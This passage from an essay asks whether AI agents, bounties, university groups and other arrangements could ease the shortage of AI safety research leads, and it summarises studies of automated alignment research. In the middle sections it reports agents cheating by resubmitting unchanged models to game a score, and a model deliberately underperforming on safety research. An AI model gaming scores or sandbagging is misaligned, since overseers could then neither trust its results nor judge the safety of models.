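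AI agents could ease the shortage or make it worse. If they replace juniors, the lead no longer has to spend time coaching. But agents work quickly, and a senior person may have to judge everything they produce. A lead with 15 hours a week for supervision can look after five juniors at three hours each, or 15 agent projects at one hour each. But if a single agent finishes ten pieces of work a week and each takes an hour to check, the same lead can keep up with only one and a half agents. Whether agents help therefore depends on whether there is a way to tell good work from bad that takes less of a senior researcher's time.

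### What employers expected in late 2025

Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. Agents were starting to write entire software features on their own. Senior engineers used agents much better than junior engineers did, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the agent's code as it was, and someone later had to rewrite it.

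The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems. John Teichman of MATS commented that AI companies still wanted iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies were starting to look for iterators with exceptional taste, or for people who were part connector.

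This evidence supports the view that agents make senior people scarcer, but it is a year old, and agents have improved a lot since. The examples are also mostly about software. An experienced engineer can often spot bad code by reading it, but a research lead may not find out for months that an experiment was pointless.

### Agents on problems with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on safety problems whose solutions are easy to check. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train each behaviour out of a small open model.

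Four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum so they could build on each other's work.

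The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would therefore score 0.5 (30 ÷ 60). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not score well by improving results on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

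For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for follow-up also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The agents could revise their methods after each result, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, so luck probably raised its score.

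In another experiment, more relevant to supervision, they started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a lead who suggested a starting point to these agents would have added little. However, the agents were free to abandon the human idea, and both groups had read the same survey of human research.

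The shared forum did part of a research manager's job by recording what each agent had tried, which stopped them from duplicating work. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a run on false agreement, the improvement fell from 23.3% of the possible gain to 17.1%. That was a single run, so the difference may be partly chance. The agents also needed supervision, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, though they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

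Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five of them for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the processors. One human researcher, paid the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for eight hours.

### Choosing between research proposals

Most research proposals have no score that a program can calculate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models would choose the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each proposal, four of them gave separate ratings, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

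Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than a coin toss. With so few pairs, a coin toss would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that humans would agree with the researcher's choice 77% of the time, based on ratings from researchers who had not been part of the same discussion.

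The 77% figure overstates how reliable human judgement usually is. Before any discussion or selection, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Sometimes one of them had misread a proposal, but they also disagreed about how well techniques would work and how to weigh importance against feasibility. When a reader of the *TASTE* announcement raised this, a co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

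Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Another test suggests that models find suitable topics more easily than they turn them into good plans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers from 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote using only research published up to 2025. The models chose the same topics and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. This comparison could penalise a model for having a better idea than anyone in the field, but expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared.

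Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone still has to find the third of the work that is missing or wrong, and this may take longer than checking a trusted colleague's work.

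### Who chooses the problems

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people decided which ten behaviours mattered, chose the tests for each one and set the rules. The agents then searched for the best method. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls this kind of work "number-go-up tasks" and wants AI companies to automate more of it. Researchers would still have to decide which measures were worth improving, but they would have more time to work out how AI might cause harm, design new measurements and interpret surprising results.

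Those are mostly a research lead's duties. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve when a new kind of failure has no test yet. Agents can help write a test, but someone has to judge whether it measures the danger or only something that resembles it.

Some safety questions may never have a reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were doing their best, and they may not be. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently revealed that GPT-6 Astra had deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks.

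The imaginary institute has $8 million a year that it cannot spend well on researchers. At $4 an hour, that money would buy two million hours of agent time, before paying for processors. At the pace of the agents in the experiment, that is enough for more than a million training methods. The institute's four leads together have about 3,000 hours a year for supervision (4 × 15 hours × 50 weeks), so they could study only a small fraction of the methods and would need a reliable test to identify the best ones.

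Agents reduce the need for research managers sooner than they reduce the need for research leads. Software can record results, summarise earlier papers and keep track of experiments. An institute with fewer juniors also has fewer people to coach, though it still needs an executive and a founder.

### Where future leaders would come from

An organisation that replaces its juniors with agents may get more research done this year but have nobody to promote in four years. In the simple growth model, cutting juniors per leader from five to two lowers the growth rate of leaders from 0.20 to 0.05 a year, so their number takes about 14 years to double instead of three and a half.

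Agents might also speed up training. A junior who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take will learn sooner which ideas fail. If training took two years instead of four, the growth rate with two juniors per leader would recover to 0.15. But a junior who accepts an agent's work uncritically, as MATS heard many do, could learn little despite seeing many results.

An institute could guard against this by having juniors choose the experiments, write down what they expect and explain the results to their lead. It could also keep hiring juniors for their future value even when agents are cheaper. Leads would have to spend some of the time that agents save them on teaching, which for a well-funded institute would be a bigger obstacle than salaries.

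### Ways to spend money with fewer new managers

Donors have several alternatives to building a new institute from nothing. Each removes some management jobs and leaves others.

| Arrangement | Research lead | Research manager | Executive | Founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes and bounties | Needed to set questions and judge entries | Left to entrants | Needed to run the scheme | Needed only to start the scheme |
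| New team in an existing organisation | Needed | Can be shared | Already there | Not needed |
| Existing team moved to safety work | Comes with the team | May come with the team | Usually supplied by the host | Not needed if a host takes the team |
| More computing power | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Focused research organisation | Needed | Needed in larger teams | Needed full-time | Needed |

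*Industrializing a small field* notes that the size of a fellowship depends on the number of mentors. Boyd Kane has proposed research bounties as an alternative to fellowships. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, funders would offer money for answers, and anyone could submit one. A newcomer would know that someone thought the question worth paying for. The organisers would not have to arrange visas or housing, and nobody would have to meet each entrant every week.

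Someone would still have to judge bounty submissions. If a bounty drew 40 papers and each took three hours to review, reviewing them would take 120 hours of expert time. Supervising one junior researcher for three hours a week takes 150 hours over a 50-week year. One MATS mentor expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour of writing and judging bounties. Kane suggested that a prediction market could decide which papers earned the money, perhaps through bets on how often other researchers would cite them. But citations accumulate slowly and favour well-connected people.

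Bounties also pay only when the work is finished. One would-be safety researcher could not justify working unpaid for nine months for a probable £60,000, but would happily take a £40,000 salary with the chance of a smaller bonus. A funder could offer that salary, but would then need grantmakers to choose who gets it.

Large prizes have the same limits on a bigger scale. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent more than $100 million. The organisers did not have to manage any of them, but each team needed its own leader and money. A safety prize would also need a target as clear as reaching space. Prizes therefore suit the kind of problem that AI agents are already good at, and agents might win many of them.

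### Adding teams or moving them

Adding a team to an existing organisation removes the need for a founder and most of the extra executive work. The team can use the host's payroll, office and recruiters, and perhaps share a research manager, but it still needs its own lead. The host's executives must also oversee another group, so a host that takes on several teams at once could repeat Redwood's mistake of growing too quickly.

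*How to turn money into AI safety?* suggests placing training programmes inside such organisations. Over two to five years, people with bachelor's or master's degrees would take part in research and produce some work that was mainly their own. This would provide both immediate research and future leads, but the host would need staff to run admissions and experienced people to supervise trainees.

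Of these arrangements, only moving an existing team brings in a research lead from outside the field. *Industrializing a small field* urges funders to offer money to whole computer science groups instead of waiting for individuals to apply. A professor already chooses projects and supervises students, and the university handles the contracts. Ten groups of six would employ as many researchers as the imaginary institute can fund, and none of the groups would need a new lead.

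But such a lead may know little about AI safety. People who study how to verify AI agreements have borrowed an idea from cryptography about catching participants who cheat only when they expect to get away with it. The post found no public sign that any safety funder had asked Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed the idea, to work on it further. Britain's Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, but only one of its grants is explicitly for verification. Someone has to know both subjects well enough to see the connection, approach the professor and explain the problem. That takes time from grantmakers and research leads, who are already in short supply.

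A team hired from industry also arrives with a manager and a shared way of working, but donors would have to compete with company pay. If the team already works on safety, hiring it only shifts the shortage to its old employer.

Computing power is the easiest of these to buy, and it creates no new management posts. It can help researchers who have a good lead to test ideas faster or on larger models. The experiments by Chen and colleagues took only half an hour on one processor. But studying failures that appear after an agent has worked for days may take many long, expensive runs, and a lead still has to decide which are worth paying for.

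### Why a focused research organisation needs a full-time leader

A focused research organisation is a non-profit team that works for a limited time on one defined result, such as a shared tool or dataset. Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps launch such organisations, models them on start-ups. The format can narrow a research lead's job, because the team does not have to keep looking for new goals.

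The leader's job is still hard to do part-time. Engineers, scientists and outside suppliers depend on one another's work, so a delay by one can hold up the others. Someone has to notice delays early, move people between tasks and drop parts of the plan that are failing. A university professor who gives the project one day a week may choose an excellent goal but will often be absent when these decisions come up. The fixed end date makes lost months harder to recover.

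A donor who wants to fund ten focused research organisations has to find ten people willing to lead one for several years. Some could be experienced project leaders from industry, each working with a scientist who helped set the goal. When the organisations close, those leaders will be available to run something else.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

*Industrializing a small field* cites the American effort to build an atomic bomb as an example of how a small field can grow quickly. The engineer Vannevar Bush obtained money and authority from President Roosevelt, then personally recruited people to organise wartime research, including work on the bomb. His recruits included MIT president Karl Compton, Harvard president James Conant, Bell Labs chairman Frank Jewett, and Caltech graduate school dean Richard Tolman.

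These men already ran some of the country's leading scientific institutions. They knew whom to recruit and had years of practice leading researchers. The government could move quickly because universities and companies had spent decades training such people. The project is therefore good evidence that a funder with enough authority can persuade existing leaders to change what they work on, but poor evidence that money can create research leaders in a year or two.

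The war made that persuasion easier by giving scientists an urgent reason to leave their usual work and their employers a reason to let them go. The bomb was also a clearly defined goal. Even so, progress could depend on one official. When British scientists reported that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, the head of the American uranium committee locked the report in a safe without showing it to the other members. Money alone would not have helped until someone with good judgement read the report.

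AI safety has no single goal of this kind, so leaders from outside would need help finding important questions that their teams can answer. Giving that help may be a better use of an experienced safety researcher's time than supervising juniors directly. If each outside group had six researchers, a lead who spent three hours a week with each of five group leaders would reach 30 researchers in the 15 hours that now support five juniors. Nobody has tested whether three hours would be enough, but a funder could try it with a few university groups before Anthropic's staff and founders can sell most of their shares.
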